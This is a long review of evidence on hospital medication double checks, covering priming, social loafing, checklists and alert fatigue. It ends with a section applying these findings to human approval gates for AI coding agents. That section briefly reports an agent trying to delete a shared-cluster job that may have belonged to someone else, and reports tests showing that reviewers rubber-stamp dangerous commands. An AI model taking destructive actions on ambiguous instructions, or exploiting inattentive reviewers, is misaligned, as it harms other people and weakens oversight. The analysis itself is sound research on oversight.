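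The hospital's electronic record had enforced the checks. When a nurse scanned a listed drug, her computer locked until a second nurse signed. Under the new rules, one nurse could check and give the drug alone, asking a colleague only if she had a question. The change did not cover heart patients, chemotherapy or intravenous feeding.

*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared the periods before and after the change. Over 40 months, 4,417 children received 37,968 doses of the drugs that had needed a double check. Reported medication events, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. The share of nurses who favoured single checking rose from 59% to 94%. Much of that shift may have come before they tried single checking, since in the 2021 account support rose from 58% to 91% after a briefing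 on the evidence.

The finding on reported events is weaker than it sounds. The published confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08% appears to describe the rate of events, which would mean only about 8 to 30 reports in the whole study. With so few reports, even a 50% rise, such as from 10 in one period to 15 in a similar period afterwards, would not be statistically significant. The 2021 account gives much higher rates, 1.21% before the change and 0.78% in the year after it, so those figures presumably measure something else.

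Ending double checks can also change how many errors staff report. When two nurses check a dose, either may notice and report a mistake, even one corrected in time. A nurse working alone can report only what she notices herself, so reports could stay level or fall while errors become more common. The bias could also run the other way if nurses were nervous about the new policy and reported more. Since hospital reporting systems miss most harm events, and probably an even larger share of harmless errors, a small change in reporting could hide a large change in how often errors occur.

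The same problem affects figures from a Singapore cancer centre, which recorded six to eight errors a year before it dropped mandatory checks and four a year afterwards. Deaths and length of stay can be measured without incident reports, but in intensive care they mostly reflect how ill the children are. The Michigan hospital would have needed observers on the unit before and after the change to find out whether errors had increased.

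Even if errors did not increase, the result may not apply to hospitals with less technology. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that computers probably calculated the doses and barcode scanners already performed many of the second nurse's checks. A second nurse may matter more where there is no barcode scanning, as in the area where RaDonda Vaught gave her patient the wrong drug.

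Scanning can miss an error in the order itself. In another case that Patient Safety Solutions describes, a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the scanner confirmed that the patient, drug and dose matched the order. After giving the insulin, the nurse had second thoughts, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated him in time.

### The cost in nursing time

Researchers have timed double checks in different ways, and the figures are not directly comparable:

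| Setting | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney children's hospital | The second nurse's time, without the search for her | 6.4 minutes per check |
| 2026 simulation trial | Extra time for an independent double check | 5.0 minutes per set of medicines |
| Michigan intensive care unit | The whole check | 9.7 minutes double, 1.9 minutes single |
| Michigan intensive care unit | Finding a second nurse | 7.5 minutes on average, range 2 to 32 |
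| Geriatric ward | Time saved by single checking | 17 hours per 1,000 doses, or 1 minute each |

The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and 69% of them needed a double check. At 6.4 minutes each, the checks took 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook now estimates that double checking at one children's hospital uses about 300 hours a day and costs A$4.5 million a year, based on more than 3,000 doses a day. She also cites an estimate of A$5 million *a day* for all of Australia. That would equal the spending of about 400 hospitals like the children's hospital, so it is best treated as a rough guess.

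Konwinski and colleagues estimated that ending the search for second nurses would save the Michigan unit about five hours a day if half its beds were full. This matters to patients as well as to budgets, because a child may wait longer for pain relief or an antibiotic while the nurse looks for a colleague, who then has to leave other work.

In the geriatric trial, double checking was associated with 0.86 fewer recorded errors per 1,000 doses. If it took 17 hours per 1,000 doses, as on the geriatric ward in the table, nurses spent roughly 20 hours for each recorded error avoided. The true figure was probably lower, because the trial missed many errors. But the doses were mostly tablets and other simple medicines, and few of the errors would have hurt anyone. Preventing a fatal dose would easily justify 20 hours, so whether double checking is worth the time depends heavily on which drugs nurses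 check.

### Checks in other industries

Other industries have not tested double checking much either. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies outside healthcare. Two concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine. Most of the studies were only of fair quality, and proofreading is very different from flying an aircraft, so they are weak evidence about industry. Still, hospitals cannot cite aviation as proof that double checks work.

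In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route in a simulated rail network. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also better at simple matching than at tasks that required them to analyse and combine information. This resembles the difference between the wrong vial and the wrong dose in the trial by Douglass and colleagues.

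The rail experiment included a comparison that the nurse trial lacked, but it did not test a single checker. It supports keeping two checks separate if a hospital is going to have two, but it doesn't show whether the second check is worth having. Nobody has yet directly compared all three methods with nurses.

### The argument over keeping double checks

ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* responded to the 2019 review. ISMP agreed that most of the studies were poor but objected to the conclusion that there was no solid evidence for double checking. It pointed out that very few of the studies tested the careful, independent check of a short list of dangerous drugs that it recommends. A hospital that makes nurses check everything, in a hurry and side by side, will get poor results, but those results are not evidence against the more careful procedure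 ISMP recommends.

This objection is fair, and the 2026 trial partly supports it. ISMP was also right to question the review's argument about harm. Errors with most medicines seldom hurt anyone, but a short list would consist of drugs chosen because errors with them often cause harm.

ISMP's reading of the older studies is less convincing. It wrote that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double checks. In one of the seven, a hospital had four reported errors in seven months of double checking and five in seven months of single checking. In another, covering 12 rural hospitals, nine out of ten errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 out of 23 when one nurse checked. Neither result means much, but the second favors single checking.

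Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one, and she has formed a coalition of hospitals and policymakers to promote the change. She is also an author of the 2019 review, the Sydney study, the 2026 trial and both works on other industries. Her advocacy does not make the findings wrong, and the 2026 trial reported a benefit that did not fit her position well. But much of the best evidence comes from one research group with a public view on the question, so more from other groups would be useful.

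ISMP and Westbrook disagree less than they seem to. ISMP does not recommend double checks for all children's medicines, or even for all high-risk drugs, and prefers barcode scanning and better equipment where these would work. It would presumably object to the Sydney policy as much as Westbrook does. They disagree about who should decide when a double check is needed, with ISMP favouring a list drawn up by the hospital and Westbrook favouring the nurse's judgement. A list protects patients when a nurse is confident but wrong, while a nurse can notice an unusual dose of a drug that nobody thought to list. A hospital could use both by keeping the list very short and expecting nurses to ask about anything else that worries them. Only four of the 82 English policies that Halligan and colleagues read required a double check when a nurse did not know the medicine.

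Double checks also serve purposes that error rates do not measure. All 82 policies required them for controlled drugs such as opioids, partly to prevent theft. Halligan and colleagues also suggest that checks may reassure nurses by letting them share responsibility. That reassurance is a benefit, but shared responsibility may also be why nurses check less carefully.

### England's test of single checking

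Researchers in England are preparing a trial that could settle part of the argument over double checks. It will conclude a five-year programme, begun in January 2025, to find out whether hospitals can cut back double checks without increasing harm (Halligan, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). Groups will join the trial at different times, and those still waiting will serve as the comparison.

Fylan and colleagues' June 2026 protocol describes a smaller feasibility study that will come first, in six services at three hospital trusts. Each service will change its policy and remove the second-signature requirement from its electronic system. One nurse will then check most medicines by following a set procedure. New or temporary nurses can ask for a *supported single check*, in which they prepare and check the medicine themselves but discuss one difficult point, such as a calculation, with a colleague.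 Cancer services are excluded.

The plan requires trust leaders to commit to not blaming nurses if something goes wrong during a single check. Halligan and colleagues expect the change to worry some nurses more than others, including those who are newly qualified or trained abroad, and those from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents. Nurses used to a second signature may feel exposed without it, even if it never made doses safer.

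Observers will watch 180 to 540 doses before wards switch to single checking and the same number afterwards, and compare them with the prescriptions. This avoids relying on incident reports, but the sample is too small to show that single checking is safe, and the researchers do not plan to test for a difference. If the error rate were 10%, even 540 doses in each period would leave an uncertainty of about 3.6 percentage points either way in the difference between the periods. The study is meant to show whether wards can make the switch and whether the measurements work.

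For the full trial, the researchers must choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in errors they would accept as no worse than double checking. A wide margin would make the trial easier to run, but the researchers might then accept an increase that matters. The choice will also depend on what counts as an error. The main outcome will again be a difference between the dose and the prescription, so the trial could miss wrong prescriptions that a second nurse would have caught.

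### What the studies show together

The simulations suggest that a second check can work, while the Sydney study found no benefit from the checks nurses do in practice. Both results can be right. In the 2026 trial, independent double checks cut the share of missed errors by about a third. Cutting ward errors by a third would give an odds ratio of 0.66 or lower, which is at the very edge of the Sydney interval for mandatory checks. So mandatory checks on the ward are probably less effective than independent checks in the simulation. The obvious difference is that ward nurses prime each other. But some ward errors, such as running a drip too fast, also happen after the check, so even a fully independent check couldn't catch them.

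The evidence is fairly strong against requiring two nurses to check nearly every dose. The policy takes a great deal of time, nurses seldom do the checks independently, as it requires, and nobody has shown that it makes patients safer. The evidence against double-checking only a few very dangerous drugs is much weaker, because hardly anyone has tested that policy on a ward. The Michigan study came closest to doing so, but it may have been based on fewer than 30 reported events.

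The studies are least informative about rare disasters, which are the main reason many hospitals keep the checks. A double check that prevented one death in 100,000 doses might be worth doing, but none of these studies could have detected an effect that small. Double checks may also cause harm by delaying urgent drugs and taking nurses away from other patients, and nobody has measured that harm well either.

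## Why second checkers miss errors and what helps them

A second checker can miss an error by skipping the step that contains it, or by checking that step without noticing the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded both. The researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could still have corrected when they double-checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently skipped that step. They most often left out the route and method of giving the drug, such as whether it should go in all at once or as a slow infusion.

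A checker can also notice an error and fail to pursue it, as Nurse 2 did when she questioned Felicity's first dose and accepted the answer. A remedy for one of these failures may not prevent the others.

### What hospital staff describe

*Double checking medicines* (2008) draws on 991 drug error reports and 40 interviews with health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Thirty-four of the 40 talked at length about double checking, and they thought staff did it inconsistently. Their explanations fell into four groups: deferring to authority, feeling less responsible because someone else was involved, checking automatically, and lacking time.

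The error reports were less informative. They showed that errors got through double checks, but the hospital did not seem to have looked into why. Armitage, who ran the study, adds in *Interruptions at the Workplace* that interruptions rarely appeared in the reports but were prominent in the interviews, perhaps because people write reports in a particular style. A hospital that relied on its incident reports would have learned little about what was wrong with its checks. Interviews have a weakness too, since someone who checked a dose without thinking may not remember doing so.

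### Priming and habit

Priming works through *confirmation bias*, here the tendency to see what one expects to see. The best experimental evidence that this matters is the simulated rail task, in which checking separately worked better than checking together. Many hospital staff do not see the problem. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three quarters of practitioners preferred to check together and only a quarter thought independence was essential.

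Habit can have the same effect even without a colleague's influence. ISMP describes checkers who perform the steps with little real appraisal, and others who stop looking once the first details seem right. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital to prepare morphine for a mannequin in a room with four hidden errors. The researchers scored seven elements of the double check, and the median pair completed one. About half of the pairs checked the dose, but only 9% checked the route. About 60% noticed that the wristband belonged to a different patient, and 55% noticed that the patient had a recorded opioid allergy. The staff knew they were in a safety exercise, so they were probably more alert than usual.

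Experienced checkers may be more prone to errors of habit. Armitage explains that slips happen when people carry out a routine without conscious control, and that experts have more such routines than novices. This fits the 2026 trial, in which experienced nurses working alone did worse than junior ones.

### Shared responsibility

Much of the evidence on social loafing comes from laboratory experiments in which people monitor machines. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw readings. The researchers told some participants they were checking alone, and others that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same decisions.

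People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions (78%), while each person with a partner checked 85 (59%). Each pair covered 125 decisions (87%) between them, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had independently checked 78% of the decisions, the pair would have covered 95%. Pairs lost about half of the expected gain because each partner checked less. The experiment was too small to show that the second person added nothing.

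Adding more people could make this worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a theoretical calculation in which each extra person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams lose the advantage and eventually do worse.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, this time with automation that sometimes failed. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. This is strong evidence that social loafing is avoidable, at least for the length of an experiment. A nurse who is told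 for years that someone is watching her results, but never receives feedback, may stop believing it.

Loafing also depends on how reliable people think the other checker is. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), Conte and Jacobs had students check transcripts for 12 errors. Some believed that a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer was also checking, either before or after them. Bertović (2016) reports in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* that those who thought the other checker was reliable made more errors, and that people could work harder to compensate for an unreliable predecessor.

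Bertović's own experiments found no loafing. The participants were mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden defects in a material without cutting it open. In the first experiment, 29 people examined ultrasound images of canister parts for spent nuclear fuel twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the task after them. On average they missed about one of the 37 defects either way. With so few misses, loafing would have been hard to detect. Bertović also acknowledges that participants may have approached both versions in the same way because they did both. The trainees may have tried hard because they were learning, or because missing a defect in a nuclear waste canister sounds serious.

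In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by another inspector, and Bertović told some of them that this inspector had years of experience. This made no difference, probably because the report contained 13 errors and the participants could see that it was poor. They found more defects than the report listed and raised fewer false alarms, but made just as many mistakes about the defects' size. Bertović interprets this as participants compensating for a weak partner. But any reasonably careful check would improve a report with 13 errors, and nobody did the task alone for comparison. On a ward, the first nurse is usually right, so the second gets little warning that she needs to try harder.

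### Deference to seniors

In a study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, junior nurses at a New Zealand children's hospital hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In an Australian hospital, new graduates were less likely to double-check when they saw senior nurses skip the check. These accounts come from interviews and focus groups, so they do not show how many errors are missed because of deference.

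Even when two nurses calculate a dose independently, they have to decide who is right if their answers differ, and the junior nurse may give way. Zhao and colleagues suggest software in which each nurse enters her own calculation and the computer flags any difference. The junior nurse then does not have to raise the difference herself, though someone still has to settle it.

### Interruptions, workload and rare errors

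In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, also in Zhao and colleagues' review, 85% named interruptions as a barrier to double checking and 65% named the lack of a second nurse. An oncology nurse quoted in *How external and internal resources influence user action* said that two nurses were supposed to confirm the infusion pump's rate together, but added, "We don't always do that, you're so busy". Each double check also interrupts a colleague, and Halligan and colleagues list these repeated interruptions among the drawbacks of the practice.

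It is less clear that busy people check badly once they start. Interruptions were not associated with accuracy in the rail experiment by McMullan and colleagues. ISMP also lists a pharmacy study in which staff caught 95% of artificial errors regardless of workload or time on shift. Perhaps time pressure mainly makes people skip all or part of a check.

Errors that could seriously hurt a patient are also rare. If one dose in 500 contains such an error and a nurse does ten second checks per shift, she will encounter one about every 50 shifts. On the other shifts, a careless check and a careful one have the same result. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Cymek and colleagues describe a related problem called *learned carelessness*, in which people gradually check a highly reliable system less.

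The automation in Cymek and colleagues' 2016 experiment never failed. People with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, but those working alone checked slightly more. So the absence of errors did not by itself make people careless within 48 minutes, although it might over years of work on a ward.

### Keeping the two checks apart

One remedy for priming is to have the second nurse work elsewhere or at another time, without seeing the first result. If no colleague is available, ISMP says that rechecking one's own work hours or days later can help, although people are better at finding other people's errors than their own. That delay may suit a pharmacist who prepares medicines in advance, but a nurse treating a patient in pain can't wait that long.

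Hiding the first result from a second checker is difficult. A chemotherapy clinic had a checklist that required the second nurse to copy the settings from the infusion pump before looking at the order, but nurses looked back and forth between the pump, the label and the order because the first items on the form appeared only on the label and the order. Researchers rearranged the form to follow the pump's screens and tested both versions in a simulation, but nurses caught no more pump errors with the new version. They concluded that they had moved the confirmation bias instead of removing it. After copying a wrong figure from the pump, a nurse might expect to find the same figure on the order.

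A hospital can also choose a second checker with different training. In Hannou and colleagues' exercise, 75% of the pairs of doctors noticed the allergy, compared with 47% of the pairs of nurses and healthcare assistants. The nurses and assistants were better at spotting the expired drug, which 69% of their pairs noticed, compared with 46% of the doctors' pairs. A nurse and a doctor might therefore catch more than two nurses. This finding is tentative because the exercise included only 24 pairs of doctors, and doctors are even harder to find on a busy ward.

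### Step-by-step checklists

The chemotherapy simulation also tested whether more specific instructions help. Ten nurses each checked 14 pumps, half with the clinic's old checklist and half with the new one, while actors played patients and interrupted them:

| Planted error | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 85–90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
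| Label did not match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order clinically inappropriate | 0% | 0% |

(The published count and percentage for the first old-checklist figure disagree slightly.) Only the improvement in detecting wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The new checklist included an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the label, which was not an item in the old list itself. For clinically inappropriate orders, the researchers added only a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, and it did not help anyone find an inappropriate order.

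*Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, a review of safeguards for intravenous drugs, reports overall detection rising from 38% to 55%. Those figures are averages of the four rows. If every planted error is counted equally, detection rose from about half to 58%, a smaller improvement.

Felicity's overdose was the kind of error that no nurse in this simulation caught. A reminder to think critically would probably not have helped her nurses either. Telling them to multiply her weight by the formulary dose and compare the answer with the screen might have helped, because they would have had to compare two numbers rather than judge whether the dose seemed right.

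### Individual feedback

To give nurses the kind of feedback that people expected in the 2018 experiments, a hospital must know which errors each nurse missed. It usually does not, because an error that both nurses miss may never be discovered.

One way around this is to use *seeded errors*, mistakes that someone inserts on purpose to measure how many the checkers catch. The pharmacy study on ISMP's list did this with medication carts and sample orders. Seeding errors at the bedside would be dangerous, since one that everyone misses could reach a patient. Simulations are safer, but staff know they are being tested. After Hannou and colleagues' exercise, each pair heard what they had missed, and 73% of participants rated their knowledge higher than before. That does not show that they caught more errors on the ward.

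Feedback could also discourage nurses from admitting real errors if managers use it to punish those who miss seeded ones.

### Getting staff to do the checks

Most hospital campaigns have tried to increase how often staff double-check, not how many errors they catch. Zhao and colleagues found four studies of such campaigns:

| Hospital | What it introduced | Double checks before | Double checks after |
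|---|---|---|---|
| US rehabilitation hospital | Training, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | 35% | 72% |
| US children's hospital, anaesthesia for scans | Meetings, reminders, weekly feedback and a place for the check in the existing safety pause | 0% | 90% |
| Chinese teaching hospital | Standard procedure, barcode tracking and audits | Not given | 100% |
| Malaysian newborn intensive care unit | Lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure | 79% | 5% |

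In the Malaysian study, which used lectures and posters, observers covertly watched nurses and found that second checks of dose calculations had almost disappeared a year later, even though several other steps had improved. The researchers attributed this mainly to the difficulty of finding a second nurse, which lectures and posters could not solve, and to reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues.

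The rehabilitation hospital counted signatures, and the Chinese hospital relied on inspections and nursing records. Neither method shows how carefully anyone checked, and nurses may check more carefully during an inspection. A second nurse can take part in nearly every check but hardly ever check independently, as the Sydney study found.

The anaesthesia project is the most encouraging of the four. Staff went through 24 rounds of small changes and made the check part of a pause they already took before a procedure. They caught four pump programming errors before the drugs reached patients, without noticeably delaying the work. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, so even this project has no detection rate.

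### Limiting checks to the riskiest cases

Doing fewer checks, as ISMP recommends, could leave time to do each one properly. ISMP tells hospitals to decide what a check should catch, then whether a second person is the best way to catch it. Nurses already make similar choices informally. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they thought a drug was dangerous or a calculation was hard, and less likely when they knew the drug well or trusted their colleague. Some of this is sensible, but familiarity and trust also make errors easy to miss.

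*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, appears to show that double-checking only some drugs is worse than double-checking all of them. Of the 35 units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that double-checked every drug (odds ratio 6.0, interval 2.1 to 18.6).

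But among the 24 units with no second check at all, 9 reported that many errors, which is much closer to the figure for units that checked everything. If second checks prevented many errors, the units without any should have done worst. The survey also counted only errors that the units knew about and were willing to disclose, and did not adjust this comparison for unit size or how sick the babies were. Units that think carefully about which drugs are dangerous may also be better at noticing errors.

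### Barcode scanning

Boredom and deference to senior colleagues do not affect a scanner. In one study that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, Dutch nurses said that scanning and electronic records completed five of the seven checking steps for them. The thesis *Drug errors in anaesthesia* compared confirmation by a second person with electronic confirmation. It found the electronic method more feasible because it did not require a second person or add to the anaesthetist's workload.

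Limited evidence suggests that scanning reduces errors. *Systemic Defenses* describes an anaesthesia safety system that included scanning, after which errors fell from 11.6 to 9.1 per 100 drug administrations. When anaesthetists scanned drugs before giving them and kept the voice prompt on, the rate was 6.0, compared with 9.7 when they did not do both. Careful anaesthetists may be more likely to do both, so scanning may not explain the whole difference.

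In a second study of such a system, errors fell from 0.049% to 0.032% of administrations. The starting rate was more than 200 times lower than in the first study, probably because the two studies counted errors differently.

Scanning also works only if staff use it. Zhao and colleagues warn that staff find workarounds when a system is slow or hard to use. At the Nashville pharmacy, technicians could override the scan. A hospital can make scanning harder to bypass, but it may still need an override for emergencies or damaged labels, and someone has to monitor how often staff use the override.

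Even a scan that nobody bypasses will not catch a wrong order like Felicity's.

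## Human approval of AI outputs and actions

A programmer who approves a coding agent's command usually sees the command before thinking about what it should be. Most review gates are therefore primed double checks, the kind that made no detectable difference on the Sydney wards. We can't infer from the hospital evidence alone how much priming matters when the first checker is a machine, but a few experiments have tested this directly.

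### The parts of a review gate

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a user who told its coding agent, Claude Code, to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

A review gate could have stopped the deletion and asked the user to approve it, but only if the deletion met the gate's *trigger*, the condition for requesting approval. When Claude Code is set to ask for approval, it asks before running commands or changing files, but not before reading them. A narrower trigger might let the deletion go ahead without the user seeing it, while a broader one might lead to forty harmless requests before the one that matters.

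What the user sees also matters. A command to delete a job might show only an identification number, perhaps with a remark from the agent that the job is the user's, which would prime the user to believe it. If the screen showed the name of the job's owner instead, the user could quickly see that the job belonged to someone else.

Here the user could verify the request by looking up the job's owner, which is the equivalent of opening the formulary. That takes time, and a programmer in the middle of something else may give the request only a few seconds. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 requests a day would take an hour and 40 minutes.

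Refusing can also take more work than approving. Approval takes one keystroke, whereas after a refusal the programmer may have to explain what was wrong or do the job by hand. Similarly, an office clerk might have to give written reasons for rejecting an AI system's recommendation but not for accepting it. Junior nurses sometimes hesitate to question senior ones, but a programmer has less reason to hesitate with an agent because there is no need to worry about offending software.

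### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, who ran the chemical plant experiments on social loafing, later tested people whose partner was a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window across them to bring each part into focus, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student examined and for how long.

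Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robotic arm had only appeared to inspect, with red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects (missing 34%), and students working alone found 4.2 (missing about 15%). The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result needs repeating with more people.

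The two groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same share of it, roughly 90%. They also gave similar ratings of their own effort and felt equally responsible. Cymek and colleagues think the students working with the robot paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, a company cannot confirm that its reviewers are paying attention by recording how long they keep a document open or whether they scroll to the end, since both groups in this experiment would have passed such checks.

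The robot was still worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a typical student working after it would have ended up with about 94 if they left its marks in place. Students working alone found about 77 (80%). But the students working after the robot contributed less than they could have. If they had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 95. Missing one more defect in 96 may not matter on a cheap circuit board, but it matters more if the few errors the machine misses are the serious ones.

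This may not have been social loafing. The students had just seen about 70 correctly marked defects in a row, which might make anyone less suspicious. An earlier experiment compared people filling gift bags alone and with a robot, and found no difference in the number of bags filled or mistakes made. But packing bags does not require finding another worker's mistakes, so the circuit board task is much closer to a review gate.

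### Doctors and wrong advice

In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

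All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so they presumably knew that chatbots make mistakes. The training did not remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

Wrong suggestions may also have misled doctors who would otherwise have got the case right, and correct suggestions may have helped doctors who would otherwise have got it wrong. Either or both effects could explain the difference between the groups, and a third group working without ChatGPT would have helped to separate them. The comparison with unaided doctors matters most to a hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot, because a tool that sometimes misleads people can still improve their decisions on average.

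### How often programmers approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. The company took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence of that. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.5% of all requests. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code offers before starting work, which suggests they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

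A planted error is much more informative, and Anthropic ran a large test that used one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The test changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

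Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue or habit, although Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it did not, testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

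It is less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary programmers. The testers worked in a special environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. Even if ordinary programmers caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

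By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Hospital staff work around slow barcode scanners for similar reasons. A company that counts permission requests as a safeguard therefore needs to know how many of its programmers still see them.

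### Prescribing alerts

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software often displays a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. Here the computer checks the human, the reverse of a review gate, but the doctor's situation is much like the programmer's. Both are interrupted often, few of the interruptions matter, and the quickest way to get back to work is to click through them.

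*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

Many of those overrides were probably right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, points out that an override may reflect a duplicate warning, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate help little, because they ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Like counts of incident reports, override rates and approval rates are easy to collect, but nobody can interpret them without knowing how often something was really wrong.

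Evidence on whether the warnings prevent harm is disappointing so far. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of eight studies with 43,413 patients, found that warnings changed what clinicians prescribed (odds ratio 2.08) but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

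A study in five Australian hospitals had a similar result. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* compared two hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction warnings to three that introduced records without them. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from before and after the change. Melissa Baysari, who led the research, told Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that the warnings had reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm. Her team had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the warnings off, because everyone assumed they worked.

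Baysari also objects that the warnings shift responsibility to clinicians. The clinician has to work out whether each new warning matters, and if a patient comes to harm, the hospital can point to a warning that the clinician dismissed. An AI company could use a review gate in the same way. If a programmer approves a destructive command as the 80th request of the afternoon, the company will have a record that a human authorised it.

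Cutting low-value warnings seems to help. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, the software warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk for intensive care patients. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Only five of the units already had interaction warnings, so the result combines the effect of removing poor warnings there with that of introducing good ones in the other four.

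A single well-targeted warning can be more effective. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for doctors treating sinus infections. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Sinusitis care that the alert did not target hardly changed, so a general improvement in practice probably doesn't explain the rise. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond, so a quick response is not always careless, at least when the message is specific and the better option is clear.

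Changing who receives a warning may also help. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, concluded that the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue was to send different warnings to prescribers and pharmacists. By analogy, a company could send an agent's request for new access rights to a security engineer and leave the programmer to judge the code.

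### The European Union's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

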